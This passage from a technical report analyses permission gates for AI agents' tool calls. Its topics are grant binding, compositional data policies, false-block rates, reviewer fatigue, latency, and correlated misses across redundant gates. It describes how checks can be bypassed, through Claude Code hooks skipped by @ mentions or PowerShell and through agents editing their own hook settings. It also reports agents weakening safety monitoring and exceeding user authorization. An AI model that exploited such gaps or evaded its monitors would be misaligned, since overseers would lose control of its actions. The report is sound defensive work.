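| The finance team lowers the refund limit. | The policy version differs. |
| The agent sends the same refund twice. | The first payment used up the grant. |

*Faramesh* (2026) also ties authorization to a digest of the exact action, and forbids any outside effect without an earlier record of permission.

Wu and colleagues tested a small Python version for one type of transfer. All 34 fixed test cases and 15 checks of a grant's lifecycle gave the expected results. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, one request tried to use a grant while another tried to revoke it, and no payment followed a revocation. These results show that software can follow the rules, but the test was easy because the grant and the simulated payment were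 in the same program. In practice, the hard part is using a grant in one company's database and making a payment in another's as a single step.

Exact matching may also be too strict. In the worked example, the recorded facts include a version number for the whole ledger, so an unrelated transaction that changed it would void the grant. On a busy system, many approvals would lapse before anyone could use them. A shop would do better to record only the facts that matter for the refund, such as the amount already refunded on that order.

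Binding an approval to a call also doesn't make the approval correct. If a manager approves a refund on order 4417 without noticing the swapped digits, the grant ensures that the payment goes to that order, even though it is the wrong one.

Retries are harder to control than copies. As Zhou and Zhang explain, a request that times out may already have succeeded, and an agent may respond by changing its plan instead of sending the same request again. After a $900 refund times out, for example, the agent might propose two refunds of $450. Each has a new digest and could get its own grant. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar problem in which two purchasing agents may each buy an item when the user wanted only one in total. They propose checking the shared limit and reserving part of it in one indivisible step. The shop could reserve $900 of the refundable amount on order 4471 before the first attempt,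 and keep the reservation until the payment service confirms what happened. The check would then reject the two smaller refunds because no refundable amount would be left.

### Safe calls that are harmful together

An agent can also cause harm through different calls that a gate would rightly allow individually. Suppose a coding agent reads a configuration file that it needs for its task and that contains a database password. It later sends a progress message to an outside contractor, which it is also allowed to do. If the message contains the password, the two calls together leak it. A gate that examines only the message might recognise an obvious password, but not one that the agent has encoded or split between several messages.

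Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, cite evidence that such combinations are common. In tests of 20 open-source agent applications, other researchers confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which required more than one tool. In another study, attackers built sequences of requests that individually looked almost harmless, and the sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time.

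The system that Schneider and colleagues propose gives every tool a policy and merges the policies before a session starts. The merged policy applies to the whole session, because the agent may pass one tool's output to any other:

| Part of the policy | How the system merges it |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the data, from Public through Internal and Confidential to Restricted | The highest level applies to the session. |
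| Ban on sending data outside the organization | One tool's ban applies to every tool. |
| Level of each security control: allow, restrict or deny | The strictest level applies. |
| Network zones where the tool may run | Only zones that every tool permits remain. |
| Maximum length of the session | The shortest limit applies. |

The system rejects a combination of tools if their merged policy covers Confidential or Restricted data and any of them can send data outside. An agent therefore can't start a session with both the file reader and the outside messaging tool. As with the strictest-verdict rule, adding a tool can make the result stricter, never looser.

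The system merges the policies of the full set of tools, because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every pair has a zone in common, but no zone allows all three.

The merging has two modes. In the default, called clearance, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data that any tool in the session handles. In the alternative, called taint, a tool with a lower label may process sensitive data, but the data keep their label and still can't leave the organization. The researchers applied both modes to a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies and counted the combinations that the system blocked:

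| Combinations of policies | Clearance | Taint |
|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| 560 groups of three | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These rates cover harmful and useful combinations alike, so they don't measure how many attacks were stopped. The researchers point out that the rates also depend on how the catalogue's policies are spread across the four levels. The catalogue suggests that many useful combinations are blocked. It labels file reading as Confidential and the command line as Restricted, so under clearance an agent can't use both in one session. Neither mode lets an agent read files and search the web in the same session, which would rule out a lot of ordinary coding work.

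Schneider and colleagues argue that blocking a legitimate combination is a recoverable mistake, while leaking data is not. They suggest refining policies that block too much, or dividing long workflows into shorter sessions that the system checks separately. But if the agent reads the password in one session and passes it to a later one, the later session starts with the label Public unless someone sets a higher one, and it could send the password out.

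The system also tracks what the agent reads during a session. Each file or record has its own label, and the session's label can rise but never fall. If *C*ₛ is the session's current level and *C*ᵣ the level of the record that the agent has just opened, the update is:

*C*ₛ ← max(*C*ₛ, *C*ᵣ)

A record can also carry a ban on sending data outside, which then applies for the rest of the session. In one of the paper's three scenarios, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then queries employee salaries. The query succeeds, but it raises the label to Confidential and adds a ban. When the agent tries to upload a file to the cloud, the system blocks the upload and ends the session. In the password example, the ban works only if someone has labelled the configuration file correctly.

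The scenarios don't show the two stages working together. Under the labels in the paper's catalogue, the initial check would have rejected all three sets of tools, because each includes a tool for reading Confidential data and a tool for sending data outside. This includes the scenario meant to show harmless work, in which an agent analyses public data and posts a summary to Slack. A company that wants to allow such work would have to relax the initial check and rely on the tracking.

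Tracking a whole session is also crude because, once the agent has read the password, the system would block every message to the contractor, even one that says only that the work will be late. Zhou and Zhang describe finer methods, such as CaMeL, a research system that tracks which values each new value depends on, so a message that doesn't depend on the password could go out. Such tracking requires much closer control over how the agent processes data.

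Labels on data don't address harmful sequences that leak no information. An agent might add a fraudster to a list of approved payees and then pay that payee's invoice, or split a refund into two payments. For these cases, a gate needs the history of earlier calls and has to apply limits to each order or payee as well as to each call.

### Covering every route, and protecting the gates

A gate can stop only the calls that reach it. In Claude Code, hooks that check tool calls don't run when the user mentions a file with the @ sign, because the software inserts the file's contents into the prompt without calling a tool. If a hook blocks the reading tool from opening a password file, an @ mention can still put the password into the conversation, and the agent might later send it elsewhere. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for such files. A user can also start a skill (a reusable set of instructions)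 by typing a command, which doesn't trigger the hook that checks the agent's own use of skills.

The agent can also reach the same result through a different tool. On Windows computers without Git Bash, Claude Code runs shell commands through PowerShell, so a hook that covers only the Bash tool never runs. A hook on the file-editing tools doesn't check a shell command that rewrites the same file. Claude Code can run another hook when a file changes, but that hook runs too late to block the change.

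A support agent may also have several routes to the customer's money. The company might put three gates in front of the refund tool but also give the agent a tool for issuing store credit, or a general web client that can reach the payment service. Keeping the payment credential away from the agent is safer. Zhou and Zhang describe designs in which a separate custodian holds the credential and carries out only the operation the user approved. An agent with a web client could then contact the payment service but couldn't authorize a payment.

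A restriction can also disappear on a route that does have a gate. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one report to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the software then issues a credential that permits sending mail without specifying the recipient or content. The mail service accepts the credential and would deliver the report to Bob. Either every later check has to receive the approved recipient and content, or an earlier one has to enforce those limits before the request leaves.

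Wu and colleagues acknowledge that EBL-Core assumes, but doesn't prove, that all routes are covered. Testing a gate can't establish this, because a missing route is one the gate doesn't check. A company has to start from the effect, such as money leaving its account, and list every tool, credential and person that can cause it.

The agent must also be unable to change its own gates. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. Claude Code normally picks up edits to hooks in a settings file during a session, so an agent that can write to that file could remove a check and then make the call that the check would have stopped. Companies can put important hooks in managed settings instead, where user or project settings can't switch them off. This protection works only while the agent lacks permission to edit the managed settings.

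The same care should apply to the scripts the hooks run and the records the gates read. For example, if the agent can edit the ticket, it can change the order number to 4417, and the scope check will then allow the refund on the wrong order.

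## What more gates prevent and what they cost

Under deny-overrides, a call runs only if every gate allows it. When every route to a customer's money passes through the registry, adding a gate makes harmful calls less likely to get through, but it also makes legitimate calls more likely to be blocked. Most calls are legitimate, so even a low rate of false blocks can disrupt a lot of work.

### How false blocks add up

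Suppose *n* gates wrongly stop shares *f*₁ to *f*ₙ of legitimate calls. If their errors are independent, the share that the whole registry wrongly stops is:

*F* = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₙ)

Five gates that each wrongly stop 0.5% of calls together stop about 2.5%. A task that needs 40 calls has to pass 200 checks, so the chance of at least one false block is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With a single gate, the figure would be 18%. Multiplying miss rates in the same way would make misses look extremely rare, but the result is accurate only if the gates' misses are independent.

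The 63% also assumes that errors are independent. If all five gates wrongly stop the same calls, the registry stops no more legitimate calls than one gate does. Errors can also cluster by task. A scope check that misreads tickets with two order numbers will block those tickets every time and let the rest through. Fewer tasks are then interrupted, but the affected ones may never finish.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the opposite arrangement, in which two checks must agree before they block a call. A fast model judge checks each call first. If it flags the call, a slower judge reasons about the same call and can let it through. On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, the two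 stages together missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone.

Even if only 0.4% of calls are falsely blocked, a 40-call task has about a 15% chance of at least one false block, assuming errors are independent. Anthropic considers this tolerable because the agent is told why the call was denied and usually finds another way, so a false block typically leads to only one retry. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person.

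### Four rule gates on airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues measured how gates affect an agent's work on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 78% of the failures they observed left the airline's records wrong without any tool reporting an error. They then added four rule gates:

- The cancellation gate blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken permit it.
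- The baggage gate blocks changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against the airline's policy.
- The passenger gate blocks any change to the number of passengers.
- The read-first gate blocks changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in the current session.

The gates run in order, and the first one to reject a call returns its reason to the agent. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded, except in the third row, which gives the estimated chance that five runs of the same task all succeed.

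| Test | No gates | Four gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 5 runs per task | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 15 new runs per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, all five runs succeed | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, 5 runs per task | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The improvement came mainly from tasks in which a gate blocked something. On those 26 tasks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The evidence for GPT-5.2 is weaker because the researchers ran that test only once, and the margin of error includes improvements close to zero. Both models are well behind the best available in late 2026.

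Reddy and colleagues also audited each gate by comparing the calls it blocked with the benchmark's correct solutions. The audit included a fifth gate, for basic economy fares, that they had left out of the main set. The last column gives the change in the success rate when they removed that gate from the set of five.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
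| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | −2 |
| Read-first | 90 | 70 | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | +6 |
| Passenger | 9 | 9 | +4 |

The researchers conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain, since it was never wrong and was the only gate whose removal lowered success. The last column supports this less well than they suggest, because removing a gate responsible for most of a 12-point gain should lower success by far more than 2 points. Removing the passenger gate, which was also never wrong, seemed to raise success. Changes this small may be noise, so the counts of correct blocks are better evidence.

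A company should audit each gate separately. The four gates together raised the success rate even though the baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, so a company that checked only the overall result would have missed the problem.

Reddy and colleagues made the gates fail open so that bugs in them wouldn't block legitimate actions. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but at a real airline a crash in the cancellation gate would let forbidden cancellations through.

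The gates were most useful when a customer lied. In one task, a customer gives false information to try to get a forbidden cancellation. The gate checks the booking record rather than relying on what the customer says, and agents with gates handled the task correctly in all 16 runs. Agents without gates did so at most once in 16.

Gates did not help in the benchmark's shop, where the tools already reject forbidden requests. On eight retail tasks, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 with gates added, which is within the margin of error. One gate repeated a check that the shop's own tool already made, and a bug in that gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

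The researchers wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same set of tasks, so performance on new tasks could be lower. They also didn't test whether a firmer instruction to the model would have produced some of the gain.

### One precondition at a bank

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tests a single gate on simulated customer service for a bank. The agent must verify a customer's identity before it changes any record. If it proposes a change before then, the gate blocks the change and returns an instruction to verify the customer first.

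They compared this gate with having no gate and with a state machine, in which code divides the conversation into phases, such as verification and execution, and offers the agent only certain tools in each. They used the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro and gave it the documents each task required.

| Setup | Runs | Runs with an unauthorized change | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 93 | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.0091 |
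| State machine | 90 | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.0155 |
| Precondition gate | 96 | 0% | 0.490 | $0.0224 |

With the precondition gate, none of the agent's 467 attempts to change a record ran before verification. The state machine was also meant to prevent changes before verification, but it checked identity only when choosing the next phase, so a change could run unchecked if the code assigned the wrong phase. Restricting the tools also made it harder for the agent to finish legitimate work.

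The zero is unsurprising, since the gate enforces exactly the rule that the researchers measured. The success rate is more informative, because it didn't fall. Its rise from 0.462 to 0.490 is too small to count as an improvement, because the researchers ran each task only once per setup.

This was also an easy test for the gate, because the agent broke the rule in only about four runs without a gate. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 41.7% of tasks under the same conditions, but Lim and colleagues report the gate's results only for DeepSeek. A test on Haiku would have shown whether an agent that often skips verification can still finish its work when a gate keeps stopping it.

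### When blocking helps the agent finish

Blocking a wrong action can raise the success rate because the action would often have ruined the task. For example, if an agent cancels a booking it should have kept, the records are wrong whatever it does next. A gate that stops the cancellation and gives a reason lets the agent explain the rule to the customer or look for a permitted change.

This works only if the agent can find an acceptable alternative. In one airline task, GPT-4o mini kept getting the same rejection from a gate and failed all five runs. Reddy and colleagues also didn't compare detailed reasons with a bare refusal, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from the explanation.

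Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, compared two gates on the same airline benchmark. ToolGuard is a rule gate that checks the details of the call and returns a fixed error message. It can look up records but can't read the conversation. PolicyGuard is a model judge that reads the whole conversation and tells the agent which step is missing. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed in all four of its runs.

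| Agent | No gate | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard hurt two of the three agents because it blocked too much legitimate work. It blocked 71% to 79% of the changes that agents attempted, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard. Of the 26 tasks that required a change, Sonnet reliably completed 13 without a gate, 5 with ToolGuard and 15 with PolicyGuard.

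The researchers found that 29 of the airline's 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups, such as whether the customer confirmed the booking. A gate that examines only the call can't check those requirements. But PolicyGuard differs from ToolGuard in both what it reads and the feedback it gives the agent, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters more. The judge also needed a checklist for each tool. With only the airline's written policy, it raised each agent's score by just two points.

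PolicyGuard caused some false blocks by applying the checklist too literally. One customer replied, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead". The judge rejected this because it wasn't the single word "yes". Gemini completed that task in all four runs without a gate, but only once with PolicyGuard. POLAR's mixed rewards, described earlier, are another case of a gate helping some agents and hurting others.

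In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured harm prevented and work lost separately. Their gate traces where the data in a file came from, so it can stop an agent from sending a harmless-looking report that contains forbidden records. With Llama-3.1-8B as the agent, the gate cut harmful outcomes from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs. In 120 harmless runs, completed tasks fell from 104 to 100.

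That small loss depended on complete records. When the researchers withheld some of the information the gate relies on and the gate blocked every call it couldn't assess, the agent completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks. Missing information can therefore prevent more legitimate work than the gate's ordinary errors do.

### When a person decides

Escalation seems less disruptive than denial, since a reviewer can still approve a legitimate call. But it takes the reviewer's time, and it prevents harm only if the reviewer notices that a call is harmful.

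Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about agents' requests, half of which were harmful. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer sees | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
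| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, but reviewers still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests even with the best display. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. In practice, far fewer than half of requests are harmful, so reviewers may be less alert than these volunteers were.

If the five gates in the earlier example escalate calls instead of denying them, they produce about one false alarm per 40-call task. At 33 seconds per review, a company that runs 1,000 such tasks a day would spend about nine hours a day reviewing false alarms alone.

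Frequent requests can make people approve out of habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure more than trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Users who approve nearly every prompt aren't necessarily careless, since most prompts are probably for harmless commands.

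Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands by having a research vendor give coding work to 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

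Anthropic was promoting auto mode. The testers also weren't protecting their own projects, so an engineer working on a live system might do better. The drop over a session is still a serious warning for anyone adding gates. The guarantee from taking the strictest verdict doesn't cover the person who receives an escalation. A new gate that sends a reviewer many harmless calls could make that reviewer more likely to approve a dangerous call that another gate escalates.

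Letting users write rules in advance doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance.

People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of those seven excessive actions. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Including the excessive actions that their rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60.4% ran. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and people who have set one may feel they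 have already taken precautions, though Yan didn't test that explanation.

Tired users may also turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had set the agent to run without asking. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

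One remedy is to limit the damage an agent can do, so that fewer actions need approval. A sandbox does this by running commands in an isolated environment with restricted access. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. This works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. A company can also deny clearly forbidden calls outright, which leaves its reviewers more time for the uncertain ones.

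### Delay and price

Rule gates and model judges differ greatly in speed. *AgentWall* (2026) applies written rules to agents on a user's computer, and *StateMirror* (2026) checks a coding agent's calls against the files that exist. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) uses a model to decide whether to execute, question or refuse each call, and *AgentBouncer* (2026) uses one to judge critical requests to the operating system. Their measurements come from different tasks and computers, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

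| Gate | Type | Added delay | Added price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWall | rules | 0.2 ms per call, average | not given |
| StateMirror | rules | 1.5 ms per call, median | no model tokens |
| Hossain and colleagues | rules | 24 ms per check, median | no model calls |
| SAFETY SENTRY | model judge | 1.57 s per step | not given |
| PolicyGuard | model judge | 7.9–19.2 s per check, median | $0.007–$0.016 per task |
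| AgentBouncer | model judge | 48 s per task | $0.0036 per task |

A judge usually adds little cost in absolute terms, but AgentBouncer increased the cost of a task by 38% and its duration from 60 to 108 seconds. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for agents, recommends that no check should need another model call while the agent runs, because the extra call doubles the delay and brings back the unpredictability that the check was supposed to control. This recommendation is too strict for requirements that depend on a conversation, where PolicyGuard did better than fixed rules.

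A registry can save time by using the judge only when rules can't settle the question. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) sends 3.1% of its decisions to a judge, which reduces the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.073. A smaller judge model also saves time, but it improves task completion less. When Kang, Yu and Hwang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, the median check time fell from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds, but the gain in reliably completed tasks fell from 12 points to six.

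The fastest judges may leave more work for reviewers and agents. SAFETY SENTRY also timed Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that took 0.15 seconds per step but returned only "safe" or "unsafe". A reviewer then has to work out what is wrong, and the agent gets no help in correcting its plan.

A gate's cost also includes the work that follows a block. Although the bank's precondition gate is a simple rule, tasks cost about two and a half times as much with it as without it. Lim and colleagues attribute the increase to longer conversations, in which the agent went back to verify customers before making changes.

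## Why separately built gates miss the same action

Companies accept the delay and false blocks of an extra gate because they expect it to reduce misses sharply. Two gates that each miss one bad action in ten will together miss one in a hundred only if their misses are independent. Separately built gates rarely meet this condition.

### The multiplication argument

The argument has three premises:

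1. Each gate misses a known share of bad actions, *p*₁ for one gate and *p*₂ for the other.
2. The misses are independent, so a miss by one gate doesn't change the chance that the other misses the same action.
3. A bad action runs only if every gate misses it.

If two gates miss bad actions independently, at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, their joint miss rate, the share of bad actions that both miss, is *p*₁ × *p*₂. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) gives an example in which a set of rules misses 13.4% of the actions it should block and a model judge misses 10.5%. Multiplying these rates gives a joint miss rate of about 1.4%.

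The promised gain grows quickly with more gates. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

The third premise holds under deny-overrides, provided that every route to the harm passes through the registry. The first is less certain than it looks, because a miss rate is measured on one set of test actions and may be quite different for the actions a company's agents actually propose. The argument depends most on the second premise, which people often take for granted. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) recommends combining input filters, tool gates, output screening and sandboxes, and adds that "Each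 layer operates independently", but layers that run independently can still miss the same actions.

### Four meanings of "independent"

Two gates can be independent in at least four ways, and gates that are independent in the first three can still both allow the $900 refund on order 4417:

| What is independent | What this guards against | How both gates can still allow the refund |
|---|---|---|
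| Code: different teams wrote the gates. | a bug in one program | Both teams check that the order exists, but not that the ticket concerns it. |
| Controllers: different people can change the gates. | one person disabling both | The finance and fraud teams each choose a limit of $1,000. |
| Sources of fact: the gates consult different records. | one false record | A planted line in the ticket mentions 4417, and the payment record shows only that the customer paid for it. |
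| Errors: a miss by one gate says nothing about a miss by the other. | misses that coincide more often than chance | Both can miss it, but only as often as the product predicts. |

Only uncorrelated errors justify multiplying the miss rates. The other three are facts about how people build and run the gates, which anyone can check by looking at the organisation and the code. Correlation between errors is a statistical property of the results, so someone has to measure it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) complain in *Modelling software design diversity* that engineers use the word "independent" too freely. Early practitioners mostly meant that the teams didn't talk to each other, and then assumed that their failures would be independent too.

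Guerin and Guerin claim that no single entity controls more than one of KAIJU's four variables. Separate control is valuable against sabotage, and separate code and records may well reduce the correlation between the gates' misses, but none of these separations shows that the correlation is zero.

### The exact formula for two gates

Score each bad action 1 for a gate that misses it and 0 for a gate that stops it. Let *r* be the correlation between the two gates' scores. It is 1 if they miss exactly the same actions, 0 if their misses are uncorrelated, and negative if each tends to stop what the other misses. Then:

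joint miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

This result is exact, whatever caused the correlation. Littlewood and colleagues derive the same result for two known programs, where the probability that both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities plus the covariance of their failures. Their standard example is two safety channels at a power plant, either of which can trigger a shutdown, just as either of two gates can block a call under deny-overrides.

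For two gates that each miss 10% of bad actions, the square root is 0.09, which gives:

| Correlation *r* | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

The correlation matters even more when the gates are good. If two gates each miss one bad action in a thousand and their misses are independent, both will miss the same action about one time in a million. A correlation of 0.1 raises that rate to about one in ten thousand, a hundred times as many. As both gates improve, multiplying their miss rates therefore underestimates the joint miss rate by a larger factor, unless the correlation also falls.

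If the two miss rates differ, *r* can't reach 1, because the gates can't both miss more actions than the better one misses alone. With three or more gates, the correlations between pairs don't determine the joint miss rate, so it has to be measured by counting the actions that all of them miss.

### Why hard cases are enough

Two teams that never communicate can still have correlated misses. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how this can happen without copying, shared tools or common training. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams each write their own version of the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority decides the output. Engineers hoped this would make flight-control software extremely reliable.

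Translated to gates, their model works like this. Imagine all the gates that developers might build for a given job. For each bad action *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of those gates that would miss it, which is a measure of how hard the action is to catch. Now pick two gates separately at random. This is the ideal of independent development, since the choice of one has no influence on the other. For any particular action, the chance that both miss it is *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all bad actions gives:

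joint miss = average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term on the right is the product from the multiplication argument. The variance term can't be negative, and it is zero only if every bad action is equally hard to catch. So if some actions are harder to catch than others, gates from truly separate teams will on average miss the same actions more often than the product implies.

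The effect can be large. Suppose 90% of bad actions are easy to catch, and each gate misses 2% of them. The other 10% are hard to catch, and each gate misses 80% of those.

One gate misses: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 9.8%

Two gates both miss: 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.80² = 6.4%

The product predicts: 0.098² ≈ 1%

A miss by one gate is evidence that the action was hard. Of the actions that the first gate misses, 82% come from the hard group, so the second gate misses about 66% of them instead of its usual 9.8%. In the formula for two gates, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.62. More gates help less and less:

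| Gates | Joint miss rate | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 0.96% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 1.1% | less than one in ten billion |

These figures assume that hard actions stay at 10% of the total. A fraudster who learns which refunds get through will send more of the same kind, and two gates together miss 64% of hard actions. The joint miss rate under attack can therefore be far higher than in an ordinary test.

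Majority voting does even worse. If a call runs whenever at least two of three judges allow it, about 90% of the hard actions get through, compared with 80% for a single judge, because most judges are wrong about them. Over all bad actions, the vote misses 9.1%, hardly better than one judge. Eckhardt and Lee show that adding versions to a majority vote can even make a system less reliable. Under deny-overrides, adding a judge can't raise the miss rate.

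In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, programs fail on two inputs in 10,000 on average, and the goal is a system that fails less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen with the spread of difficulty across inputs that Eckhardt and Lee considered reasonable. They had to assume that spread because hardly any data existed.

The result holds on average across all the gates that developers might have built. A particular pair may do much better, and could even miss entirely different actions. But a company that knows only that two teams worked separately has no reason to expect its pair to do better than average.

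Some evidence suggests that difficulty varies a lot in agents' work. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, cites a study of models that choose actions in agent loops, in which the errors of 14 competent systems concentrated on the same 141 situations. The study didn't test gates, but a model judge has to assess much the same situations.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California. It described a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students wrote in Pascal and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set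 of 200 random test cases, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program.

The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs.

Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Writing the programs at different universities didn't prevent shared faults either, since those that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities.

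One of these faults concerned three points on a straight line. A program can test for this by computing the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they are in line. At least two programmers handled only one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 of those inputs. The specification was clear, but the programmers had overlooked the same part of a geometry problem.

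Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independence was false for this problem. They acknowledged that the programs were short and that the result might not extend to others. Redundancy still reduced failures substantially, though much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. On average, three of their programs voting together failed on 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for a single program.

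Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students at UCLA criticized the experiment for years. They argued that its student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They noted that in a later UCLA experiment, only one identical pair turned up among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

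In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence. Programs fail together when they are wrong on the same input, and many of the coincident failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated. They found no sign that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. They also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities that had reached the same conclusion.

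Their reply is convincing on the main point, and it applies equally to gates. A rule gate may let a $900 refund through because of a misnamed field, and a judge may allow the same refund because a note claims that a manager approved it. A code review would list these as two unrelated weaknesses, but together they let the refund through.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of them failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Of the 146 pairs in different languages whose programs both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs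 drew the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for three. But the experiment suggests that if a company has several coding agents write its rule gates from the same policy document, every gate may contain the same misreading, even if the agents use different models or languages.

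### Choosing gates with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's gloomy result assumes that both teams draw on the same range of possible designs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the developers deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, *θ*ᴬ for one and *θ*ᴮ for the other:

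joint miss = (average of *θ*ᴬ)(average of *θ*ᴮ) + covariance of *θ*ᴬ and *θ*ᴮ

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens if the actions that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and the two gates then miss the same action less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* finds the same possibility for redundant hardware.

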